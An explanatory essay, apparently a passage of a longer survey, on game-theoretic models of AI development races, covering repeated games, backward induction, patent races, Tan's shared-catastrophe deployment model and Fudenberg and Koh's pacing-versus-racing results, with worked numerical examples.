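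Patience also reduces the trust that restraint requires. Suppose that a lab must choose between playing the grim trigger and always rushing, and thinks its rival will do one or the other. At a discount factor of 0.6, the grim trigger is the better choice if the lab is at least 50% confident that its rival will play it too. At 0.9, about 6% is enough, because the lab risks one bad round for the chance of a long run of good ones. This fits the experiments reviewed in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), which suggest that a cooperative equilibrium is necessary but not sufficient for high rates of cooperation, and that much depends on what players believe about each other's strategies.

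Focal points can help align these beliefs. A focal point is a solution that stands out, so each player expects the others to choose it. Ivaldi and colleagues note that even firms that want to avoid a price war may be unsure what would upset their competitors. They might all agree not to cut prices and still disagree about whether a Christmas promotion is acceptable. Labs that all intend to "test responsibly" could have the same problem. A rule against releasing any model that fails one particular test gives them less to disagree about, although a lab could follow it and neglect every other danger.

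Labs can also talk to each other. Green and Porter think their equilibrium is so complicated that it is natural to assume firms explicitly agreed to it, though they grant that it could arise without an agreement. Gerlach (2006) models firms that each get an imperfect private signal of demand, and finds that communicating when demand is high lets them coordinate their prices and avoid price wars. Talking doesn't change the payoffs, so it cannot make restraint an equilibrium for labs that are too impatient. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree on, since explicit collusion is usually illegal.

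### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would lead AI companies to keep up an acceptable level of safety work while they compete on everything else. They start from a single round. If a company believes that its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. From this they derive five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

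- high trust, or a higher p
- shared upside, or a higher R
- low exposure, or a higher S
- low advantage, or a lower T
- shared downside, or a lower P

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, small improvements in these conditions have no effect, since defecting is better at any level of trust. In a repeated game, even small improvements can make restraint easier to sustain. If the law made a lab pay 1 in damages for rushing alone, T would fall from 5 to 4, and the threshold for the grim trigger would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Raising S from 0 to 0.5 wouldn't change the threshold, but at a discount factor of 0.6 it would lower the confidence a lab needs in its rival from 50% to 33%.

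Askell and colleagues expect a real race to involve many interactions. They therefore think their one-shot analysis is more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, since companies can build trust early and retaliate later. Repeated play also requires a different kind of trust, in which a company believes that its rival will cooperate if it does and defect if it doesn't. If it were sure that its rival would be careful regardless, it would have no reason to hold back.

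Some features of the AI industry make cooperation harder. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race tempts companies to cut corners, and each expects its rivals to be tempted too. A company that underestimates the danger sees little harm in defecting, which gives more cautious companies a reason to distrust it. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting such mistaken beliefs, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more outside scrutiny and rewarding high safety standards. They suggest that rivals open up in small steps, so that no one gains much by cheating at any single step. They also see value in some forgiveness, since a misunderstanding could otherwise lead to growing distrust.

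Outside enforcement may still be necessary. Askell and colleagues compare two industry self-regulation programs, Responsible Care in the US chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear program more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties.

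The paper acknowledges that its analysis treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that companies fully understand each other's actions. It also says that the advantages of repeated play could largely disappear if progress came in a sudden leap, because a single system might give one company the equivalent of many years' lead. The race would then be closer to a one-shot game, and customers, courts and competitors might all react too late to matter. The paper suggests that in this case safeguards set up beforehand, such as industry rules or international oversight, may work better than penalties afterwards.

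## A race with a decisive prize: how restraint unravels from the end

The threat of future racing can hold a lab back only while there are future releases to race over. There would be none after someone won a decisive prize, a reward so large and lasting that winning it ends the competition. AGI would be such a prize if the first company or country to build it could keep everyone else from catching up.

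### Counting back from the last release

Suppose the two labs from the previous section know that they will each make exactly ten releases. As before, each lab earns 3 per release if both test and 1 if both rush, while a lab that rushes alone earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Nothing follows the tenth release, so both labs rush it. Each lab knows that the other will rush the tenth whatever happens at the ninth, so both rush the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth release and so on back to the first. Each lab earns 10 over the whole race, although each could have earned 30 if both had tested every release.

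This reasoning from the last move to the first is called backward induction. According to *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), defecting in every round is the only Nash equilibrium of such a game, although people in experiments often cooperate for a while, perhaps because they are unsure of each other's motives or options.

Uncertainty about when the race will end doesn't sustain restraint if there is a latest possible date. Suppose the last release could be any from the fifth to the tenth. If the race reaches the tenth, both labs know that it is the last and rush it. Since they will rush the tenth whatever happens on the ninth, they have no reason to hold back on the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier release.

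### A finish that only becomes more likely

Restraint can unravel even if there is no last round. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma that could go on forever. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator loses 3. By the formula in the previous section, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 0), or 0.6. The chance of another round starts high and falls towards 50% without reaching it. Defecting in every round is then the only equilibrium, however slowly the chance declines.

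The table applies these payoffs to two labs. The chance that release t is followed by another is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ, and the labs have no other reason to discount the future.

| Release | Chance of another release | Gain from rushing now | Later loss from rushing now, if both labs would otherwise keep testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 67% | 3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 56% | 3 | 2.5 |
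| 40 | 51% | 3 | 2.1 |

At the first, fifth and tenth releases, the later loss seems large enough to deter rushing. By the twentieth it is too small, and it keeps shrinking. Both labs will therefore rush the late releases, so a lab has nothing to lose later by rushing the release before those, and so on back to the first. The loss of 9.8 in the first row deters neither lab, because it assumes that both would otherwise have kept testing, and they would not have.

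If a lone rusher earned 4 instead of 5, a lab would gain 2 by rushing. The later loss stays slightly above 2 throughout the race, so the labs could then test at every release. The loss from testing while another lab rushes also matters. With the payoffs of the ten-release race, the labs could at least take turns rushing as long as the chance of another release stayed at 25% or more. They would then have that arrangement to lose, so restraint would not have to collapse as soon as the chance fell below the 50% threshold.

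Restraint therefore depends on how likely the race is to continue at each stage. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó had people play prisoner's dilemmas with a random ending and found that they cooperated more when another round was more likely. A lab that thinks AGI is close should expect the chance of another round to fall, and its rival should expect it to cooperate less as a result.

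Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, study games in which the chance of another round falls toward zero. If players can only test or rush, restraint unravels. If they can vary their care by small degrees, some restraint may survive, provided that the chance doesn't fall too fast. Under their condition, as Benoît and Krishna restate it, even a tenfold drop each round is slow enough, but squaring the chance each round (0.5, 0.25, 0.06) makes it fall too fast. Labs might therefore test at the start and gradually lower their standards as the finish approached, because a less demanding standard is less tempting to break.

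### Patent races: small leads and leapfrogging

The two labs have been level so far, but economists have studied what happens when one competitor is ahead by modeling patent races, in which the first firm to make an invention wins the whole prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a small lead ends such a race. In the paper's first model, a firm's chance of success grows with its experience, and two firms would both lose money if they kept researching until one of them succeeded. One firm starts slightly earlier. If both continued, this leader would be the first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable even against an active rival. The follower would then face a loss and drop out. Since both firms can foresee this, the follower drops out at the start, even if its chance of winning is almost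 as good as the leader's.

The follower will stay in the race only if it has some chance of becoming the favorite, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. It has that chance if the invention takes two steps and it might finish the first one sooner by luck. It may also have a chance if the leader takes time to notice the follower's progress, because the follower can catch up during that lag.

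In a numerical example of their model of the detection lag, a patent is worth 20. In each period, a firm can advance one step at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 3, and it learns its rival's choice only afterwards. The leader has one step left and the follower two. If the leader takes one step, the follower can draw level by taking two, which gives it an even chance of the patent. If the leader takes two, the follower's effort is wasted. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 70% of the time, and the follower drops out 80% of the time. A follower that is two or more steps behind always drops out, and the leader then continues at the slower, cheaper pace of one step per period.

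The shorter the detection lag, the smaller the lead needed to end the race. Quick detection reduces racing here by discouraging the follower, whereas in the repeated games of the previous section it did so by making punishment faster. A larger prize has the opposite effect, since it keeps firms racing at full speed over a longer stretch.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players who move in turn, with no luck involved. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition can affect its behavior only in the first stage. In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) explains that whether a player is far enough ahead to make its rival give up depends on how much each values the prize, how patient and efficient each is, and how far each has to go. A player further from the finish can therefore be the stronger player if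 it values the prize much more. He also finds that a player gains some advantage if it cares only about stopping the other from winning. A country that mainly fears domination by a rival may be in this position.

When progress depends partly on luck, a follower is less likely to give up. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, likewise find that both firms work harder if the follower catches up. In a related model by Vickers, the prize goes to the first player to get a certain distance ahead, and both players slow down markedly once one has a lead.

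These results about speed bear on safety if a leader with no close rival uses the extra time to be careful, as it does in *Racing to the Precipice*. But a follower may also gamble to catch up. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in the race because a risky move might let it close the gap. Without such moves, a tiny lead ends the contest. In an AI race, the gamble might be to deploy a system that no one has tested properly, and the damage could reach far beyond the follower.

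### Tan's suicide region

The finance researcher David Tan models a race in which such damage falls on everyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states compete to deploy AGI, and the game ends when either deploys it. Waiting makes AGI more likely to be safe. After τ years of safety research, the probability is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. If λ is 0.2, the probability is 18% after one year, 63% after five and 86% after ten.

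A safe AGI is worth V in total, and the state that deploys it pays a cost of I. The other state receives a share S of V, which Tan expects to be close to zero. An unsafe AGI costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

- for the state that deploys: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other state: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state is first or second, so it doesn't affect which the state prefers. If S is zero, being first is better whenever V is greater than I/π. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The suicide region lies between these two thresholds.

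The next table shows both thresholds when I is 10, D is 100, S is zero and λ is 0.2.

| Years of safety research | Chance that AGI is safe | Being first is better if V exceeds | Deploying has positive expected value if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 55 | 507 |
| 5 | 63% | 16 | 74 |
| 10 | 86% | 12 | 27 |
| 20 | 98% | 10 | 12 |

If V is 50 after five years, the state that deploys expects a payoff of −15 and the other expects −37. Doubling D would raise the second threshold from 74 to 132 but leave the first at 16. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region between the two thresholds without delaying deployment. Tan expects limited accidents to change little for the same reason.

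In the model, V varies randomly over time, but Tan points out that this doesn't affect the thresholds, which come from static payoffs at the moment of deployment. He leaves the best time to deploy and the value of waiting to future research. The comparison between being first and being second therefore assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy.

Waiting can be the better choice if the other state would also wait. Suppose V stays at 50, both states wait until year ten, and each is then equally likely to be first. Ignoring discounting, each expects about 3, compared with −15 from deploying in year five.

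Backward induction shows why the two states would struggle to wait that long. A state that deployed just before year ten would be sure of coming first and could expect almost 20 instead of 3. Its rival would foresee this and deploy slightly earlier. The same reasoning pushes deployment earlier and earlier until being first is no better than being second. In the example, this happens little more than a year into the research, when the chance of safety is only 20% and both states expect −80. A state without a rival would gain nothing by deploying before about six and a half years. The unraveling is this severe because either state can deploy at any moment and the other cannot respond.

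The cancellation also depends on both states being equally likely to deploy a safe system. A state that rates its own AGI as 70% safe and its rival's as 60% has an extra reason to go first, worth 0.1 × D. Tan calls this the saviour premium. With D at 100, the premium is 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment. A worse catastrophe would make the state hurry more. By the same formula, a state that thought its rival's AGI was more likely to be safe would have a reason to let the rival win.

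### Endings that leave something to lose

Restraint can survive a known last round if the players still have something to lose at the end. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, a game repeated a large but finite number of times can have almost as wide a range of equilibrium average payoffs as one repeated forever. The main condition is that each player has more than one equilibrium payoff in the one-shot game, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma.

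Suppose the two labs in the ten-release race could also sabotage each other. If both do, each gets −2. Sabotage is worthwhile only against a lab that also sabotages. A single release now has two equilibria, mutual rushing and mutual sabotage. The labs can plan to test the first nine releases and rush the tenth, but sabotage each other at the tenth if either has rushed earlier. A lab that rushed the ninth release would then gain 2 but lose 3 at the tenth. With a discount factor of at least 0.67, both labs test every release except the last.

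After a violation, both labs would rather forgive it and get 1 each than carry out the sabotage and get −2, so the plan's threat of sabotage would not survive renegotiation. A punishment that benefited the wronged lab would be more convincing. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, study equilibria that survive renegotiation. In long games, the payoffs of these equilibria approach either a single outcome or a range of efficient ones.

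Players can also give themselves something to lose by defecting. In their 1998 paper, Benoît and Krishna imagine two players who pay into a joint bank account at the start of a long prisoner's dilemma, and by the end it holds 8. Each player then proposes a division, and they receive the money only if their proposals match. They plan to split it equally unless one has defected, in which case the other gets everything. A player who defects in the last round gains 3 but loses their half of the account, worth 4, so both cooperate to the end. Two labs could set up such a fund, provided that winning the race didn't enable one of them to seize it.

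Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the example with V at 50 after five years of research, the first state to deploy would no longer have an advantage if the other received more than 34% of the prize. A share of 44% would raise the threshold to the level chosen by a planner who counted both states' losses. But the winner would have to hand over the share after it had won, when the loser may be unable to force it to. Tan also suggests that states deposit money before they deploy and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. To match the planner's threshold, the deposit would have to be twice D, which he concedes is impossible when D is the loss from global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still make a state wait for a higher V.

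Even a prize that isn't decisive can cause a rush. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies whose AI systems improve with development time, where the first to release takes the larger part of the market. Suppose a system reaches 63% of its maximum quality after a year and the companies discount the future at 10% a year. A company without competitors would release after 2.4 years. Competition shortens this to about 1.7 years if the first to release gets 51% of the market, and to about ten weeks if it gets 80%. Qi also finds that voluntary commitments can sustain a delay if they are public and violations are detectable.

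Whether one victory settles the race may depend on how intensely the firms' products compete. Vickers models a sequence of patent races and finds that intense competition can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can lead to frequent changes of leadership. The loser of one race can respond in a later one only if the lead can still change hands.

The result also changes if the loser can retaliate. Tan compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a state can strike first or hold back. If a failed strike would bring devastating retaliation, the prize needed to justify a strike rises with D, so a greater disaster is a stronger deterrent. The same formula gives the prize above which deploying AGI has a positive expected value. The two cases differ because Tan assumes that holding back keeps the peace in the standoff, but that in the AGI race the rival would then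 deploy. If each state could still seriously damage a rival that had deployed AGI, each might expect the other to hold back, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan rules this out by assuming that the winner would dominate the loser completely.

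## Cooperating against Catastrophe: two firms that can slow down or speed up

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms keep developing AI and earning profits for as long as no disaster happens, whereas Tan's race ends with the first deployment. A firm that slows down can speed up again at any moment. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is irreversible.

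### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm raises its capability A at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety research raises a threshold at a constant speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. The less capable firm adds nothing to the hazard. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

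Firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability, A_j is its rival's, and α is greater than β. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that gains 0.1 in capability raises its own profit by 22% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If both gain 0.1, both profits rise by about 11%. A firm therefore benefits from shared progress, but benefits more from getting ahead of its rival. Both firms discount later profits at a rate r.

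The examples below apply the paper's formulas to numbers chosen for illustration: α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.7 above the threshold. The unit of time can have any length. If it is ten years, the firms discount the future at 30% a year and the hazard is 7% a year, which gives about a 50% chance of disaster in the first ten years above the threshold.

### Racing, pacing and waiting for the other firm

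A firm that follows the racing strategy develops at full speed in every position. Suppose both firms start level at the threshold and race. Their profits grow at the rate α − β, so with a constant hazard λ, each firm's expected discounted profit is

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/2.7 = 0.370.

If both pace instead, they stay exactly at the threshold. Their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no hazard, and each firm gets

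1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400.

These values are multiples of the profit a firm would earn in one unit of time at its current rate. If the unit is ten years, pacing is worth 4.0 years of current profit and mutual racing is worth 3.7.

The pacing strategy also has to cover cases where the firms are unequal or already past the threshold. A firm that is behind always goes at full speed until it catches up. The table shows what firms do in all other cases.

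| Position of the more capable firm | If the firms are level | If one firm is ahead, the leader's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Full speed | Full speed |
| At the threshold | Speed g | Speed g if waiting for the follower pays, otherwise full speed |
| Slightly above it | Pause | Pause if waiting for the follower pays, otherwise full speed |
| Far above it | Full speed | Full speed |

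A leader may let its rival catch up because it can keep its lead only by racing on above the threshold, with a disaster possible at any time. If it waits, it loses the lead, but once the firms are level they will both pace, and the danger is gone. The follower will not slow down until it is level, because it earns more the closer it gets and adds no danger on the way. It also has reason to hurry because a slow follower makes waiting less attractive to the leader.

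In the example, a leader at the threshold waits if its lead is no more than about 0.098 and races forever if its lead is larger. A lead of about 0.098 lets it earn about a third more than the follower, which needs about two years to catch up.

Level firms that have already passed the threshold face a similar choice. In the example, they pause only if safety research will catch up with them within about eight months. If catching up would take longer, the profit they would forgo and the danger they would face while waiting outweigh the benefit of pacing afterwards, so they race forever. The same firms would have preferred pacing if they had started at the threshold, so restraint may have to begin before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

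With a constant hazard, a leader either pauses immediately or never pauses. If the hazard grows with distance, a leader that starts above the threshold may race a little further before pausing. The follower draws level during the pause, and both firms then wait for safety research to catch up.

### Two cutoffs for the hazard

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the conditions under which each strategy, used by both firms, is a Markov perfect equilibrium. These conditions depend on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give mutual racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. If the actual hazard is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it.

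| Effective hazard | Racing strategy | Pacing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | No equilibrium has level firms at the threshold pacing forever |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

At the cutoffs themselves, both strategies are equilibria.

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. In the example it is 0.5, or 5% a year. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms are better off racing. Whatever its rival does, each firm can also guarantee itself at least the value of mutual racing by going at full speed, so neither would accept less. The game is then like the deadlock in the first section.

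That doesn't show whether racing is good for anyone else, because the only loss the firms count is their own future profit. At a hazard of 4% a year, which is below the lower cutoff in the example, the firms would still prefer to race, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be about one in three.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is how much faster a firm's profit grows if it races instead of pacing while its rival's behavior stays the same. In the example it is 1, or 10% a year. If a leader at the threshold paces while its rival always races, the leader gives up this extra growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 10% a year, even a short period of safety is worth the lost growth, so racing in every position is no longer a best reply.

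Between the cutoffs, the game resembles a stag hunt. Both firms prefer pacing, but each wants to pace only if the other will. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with the same α, β, r and g and an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it races, it gets 0.345. If it waits and the rival keeps racing after catching up, it gets 0.340, because it gave up its lead for only a brief period of safety. If it waits and the rival would pace after catching up, it gets about 0.370 by the paper's formula. A firm between the cutoffs therefore cannot bring about cooperation just by slowing down. It also needs good reason to think its rival will stop racing once they are level.

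### Danger, safety research and patience

Greater danger favors pacing because it makes racing less valuable without changing the value of pacing at the threshold. In Tan's race, a worse catastrophe did not delay deployment because each state expected the other to deploy anyway. Here, the size of the danger matters because one firm's restraint can lead its rival to hold back too.

Faster progress in safety also favors pacing, since firms that stay at the threshold can then develop more quickly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 10% a year to 3% and 6%. A hazard of 7% is then above both cutoffs, so pacing is the only one of the two strategies that is still an equilibrium. If g instead falls to 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 8% and 16%. The 7% hazard is then below both, so only racing is an equilibrium.

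When the hazard depends on distance from the threshold, faster safety research also has an opposing effect. It keeps a race closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this never outweighs the fact that firms give up less by pacing, as long as the hazard doesn't rise more and more steeply with distance.

Patience makes no difference if the hazard is constant, because the discount rate r appears in neither cutoff. It matters if the hazard grows as the race goes on, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages. In the illustration with an effective hazard of 0.9, r is 3 and the actual hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above the threshold. With the same physical danger but an r of 2, the effective hazard would be about 1.12 and pacing would be the only equilibrium. With an r of 10, it would be about 0.33 and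 racing would be the only equilibrium.

### When firms remember who cheated

Fudenberg and Koh also study all subgame-perfect equilibria, including those in which firms respond to past conduct as well as to current positions.

Proposition 3 is about the threat of future racing. Two firms that start level at the threshold can pace permanently in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if, at every capability they would reach, each gets at least as much from pacing as from mutual racing. When this condition holds, a grim trigger is enough to sustain pacing. In the example, pacing yields 0.400 and mutual racing yields 0.370, so the threat works.

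The result holds for many kinds of profit function and for firms whose profits differ. It assumes that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, where α is now the smallest proportional gain a firm can get from its own progress. This limit makes the threat credible, because racing is then a best reply to racing from any position.

Unlike in the repeated games discussed earlier, the rival responds at once, so a firm that cheats never races alone for a round. Each firm therefore only has to compare a future in which both slow down with one in which both race.

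Pacing must also be worth more than racing at all later capability levels. If profits rose sharply enough at some advanced level to make racing from there worth more than pacing, the firms could no longer count on permanent pacing, even if pacing was better at every earlier level. A decisive prize creates the same problem.

With the exponential profits of the main model, the condition in Proposition 3 is that the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is the lower cutoff of Theorem 1. Memory therefore never makes permanent pacing possible where it was impossible without memory.

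The two strategies for sustaining pacing differ in what happens after a mistake. Under the grim trigger, a firm that briefly goes too fast starts a permanent race. Under the Markov pacing strategy, a firm with a small lead waits for its rival, and then both pace again. Both strategies work under the same condition, so the firms do not need the harsher grim trigger to keep each other at the threshold.

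Theorem 2 shows that both firms race in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the discount rate r plus the effective hazard is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). With α = 2 and β = 1, that sum must be more than 50% a year. Each firm can guarantee itself the value of mutual racing, and under these conditions no other path gives the two firms a higher total, so any other arrangement would leave at least one firm with less than it could get by racing.

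At the example's discount rate of 30% a year, this second condition fails whenever the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Proposition 3 still rules out permanent pacing there, but Theorem 2 does not rule out other arrangements, such as taking turns. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some hazards between the two cutoffs, taking turns can give both firms more than pacing does. One firm races while the other waits, and if either breaks the pattern, both race forever.

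Alternation works in this construction only if the discount rate, r, plus the hazard is less than α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows while it develops and its rival waits. Suppose r is 12% a year, the hazard is 7% and α is 20%. Profit then grows slightly faster than the 19% a year that discounting and the hazard take away, so a firm's turn is valuable enough to make up for the time it spends waiting. But taking turns moves the firms above the safety threshold, which they would never cross if they paced, so the path that is best for them together isn't necessarily the safest.

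Theorem 2 also limits how risky any subgame-perfect equilibrium can be if r is greater than α, safety research moves at more than half of full speed, and the firms start level at the threshold. A firm can always pause and let its rival lead. The rival then has reason to avoid a disaster to protect its own profits, and doing so also protects the firm that paused. Each firm can therefore count on a minimum payoff that equals or sometimes exceeds the value of mutual racing. If disaster were too likely by any given date, the firms' average payoff would fall below this minimum, so no equilibrium can be that dangerous.

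### Models that stay hidden until deployment

These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm develops each model internally and deploys it after a fixed lag L. Its rival learns about the model only at deployment, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and create danger.

A firm can now race in secret for a time L while its rival paces. When the rival finds out, it starts racing too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the cheater keeps a lead of (1 − g)L until a disaster occurs.

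Let B(L) be the value of racing in secret, counted from the release of the first model that the firm developed after it began to cheat. It has two parts: profits during the time L when the rival's released models still follow the pacing path, and profits after that, when both firms' models advance at full speed. With the example's numbers, it comes to

B(L) = 1/2.2 − (1/2.2 − 1/2.7)e^(−2.2L).

With no lag, B is 0.370, the value of mutual racing. As the lag grows, B approaches 0.455, the value of racing against a rival that paces forever. Pacing is worth 0.400, so it lasts only if B(L) is at most that. The maximum lag is therefore about 0.20 units of time, or two years if a unit is ten years.

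The next table repeats the calculation for other hazards, again with a unit of ten years. Pacing is worth 4.0 years of current profit in every row.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of mutual racing, in years of current profit | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.3 | Pacing impossible |
| 6% a year | 3.8 | 0.9 years |
| 7% a year | 3.7 | 2.0 years |
| 9% a year | 3.4 | 6.1 years |
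| 12% a year | 3.1 | Any lag |

The lags in the table depend on the choice of a ten-year unit. The two-year limit depends on how much a firm can gain before its rival notices. If profits, discounting, the hazard and both kinds of progress all moved ten times as fast, the limit would shrink to about ten weeks.

At a hazard of 7% a year and a lag of three years, both firms would still prefer pacing to a race, but each would gain by racing secretly. The lag turns a stag hunt into something like a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 10% or more, the length of the lag doesn't matter, because a firm that races while its rival paces adds 10 percentage points a year to its profit growth and the hazard offsets at least that much. The firm would therefore pace even if its rival never responded. Firms that had to fix their schedules in advance would also choose pacing only at a hazard this high.

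Fudenberg and Koh find that, for any lag and even at a very high hazard, racing is a Nash equilibrium for two level firms, as well as pacing. If the rival races, a firm that slows down loses profit without making anyone safer, because the rival still determines the hazard.

Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, to follow research inside a company. If rivals learned about a company's faster program while it was still internal, the company would have less time to build a lead. This would help most between the two cutoffs, because below the lower one openness would not make firms want to pace, and above the upper one they can sustain pacing without it.

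In this version, a hidden model cannot cause a disaster until the firm deploys it. If models could do serious harm before deployment, firms that kept their released products at the threshold might already be in danger.

### Two firms, outside safety progress and a known hazard

The results in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are for two firms. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs competing for a commercial prize and finds that the incentive to race can be stronger with more competitors. Each lab receives the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only part of the danger it adds. In the illustrative calibration, each lab puts 11% of its computing power into capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and the limit of 95% when there are four.

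Those figures are based on the assumption that adding a lab doesn't change the total danger at a given level of research. If each extra lab brings its own danger, the labs may do less research as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Each lab in this model chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so the model shows how the temptation to race changes with the number of labs, but not whether three or four labs that could respond to each other would manage to pace.

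Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms cannot raise g by spending more on safety, and that a pause frees no staff or computing power for safety work. The benefit of faster safety research depends partly on how it reduces danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the speed at which firms can develop without any risk, which favors pacing. In Gan's model, some danger always remains, and additional safety knowledge leaves less of it for a delay to remove. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, while a common rule on research shares would lower it to about 4%.

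Finally, both firms know where the safety threshold is and how quickly the hazard rises beyond it. If they disagreed, the more optimistic firm could prevent pacing. In the example, a firm that estimated the hazard at 4% a year instead of 7% would value mutual racing at 4.2 years of current profit, more than the 4.0 it could get from pacing. It would race from the threshold even if its rival was ready to pace.

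## Fixed schedules compared with strategies that react

At moderate hazards, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves only because each expects the other to respond if it speeds up. No such response is possible with open-loop strategies, because each player chooses its whole schedule at the start. The game is therefore still one-shot, even though the schedules may cover decades. A company that considers doubling its research budget assumes that its rival's spending will stay as planned.

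### A race in which nobody needs to react

In some races, assuming fixed schedules doesn't change the result. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) models identical firms that compete for an invention before a fixed deadline. Each firm gains knowledge at a rate u, which it can change at any time, and faster research costs more. Its chance of success in the next instant is proportional to u. The firms can base their effort on how much knowledge each has accumulated, but in equilibrium their effort depends only on the date, as if they had fixed their schedules in advance.

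Only current effort affects the chance of success. A firm with ten years of research behind it is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started today, if both work equally hard. A firm therefore learns nothing useful by observing how much knowledge a rival has accumulated.

Effort depends on the date because there is a deadline. In Reinganum's formula for an invention with perfect patent protection, two firms far from the deadline work at about two thirds of their final rate, after adjusting for discounting. A firm that fails early can still win later, so immediate success adds less than the full value of the patent until the deadline, when no later chance remains. With five firms, early effort is about eight ninths of the final rate, because each firm is less likely to get another chance.

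Fudenberg and colleagues object that such a contest is not really a race, since no firm can pull ahead. Reinganum warns that the result will not hold under other assumptions about the chance of success. In an AI race, the result would fail if a lab's past research made its next breakthrough more likely.

### Arms races solved both ways

Fixed schedules and strategies that react give different results when one player's accumulated stock matters to the other. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of Competitive Arms Accumulation* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 1990) compares them in an arms race between two countries. Each government taxes its people to buy weapons, which leaves less for consumption. A country's security depends on how far its stock of weapons exceeds the other's, so an equal increase on both sides makes neither country safer. If the countries maximized their joint welfare, they would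 buy no weapons and let the existing ones wear out.

Without an agreement, both countries keep buying weapons, but they end up with fewer weapons and higher welfare in the Markov perfect equilibrium, where each can monitor the other's stock, than in the open-loop equilibrium. An extra weapon makes a country more secure at first, but its rival is then less secure and buys more weapons too, which removes part of the gain. A country that expects this response has less reason to buy the weapon.

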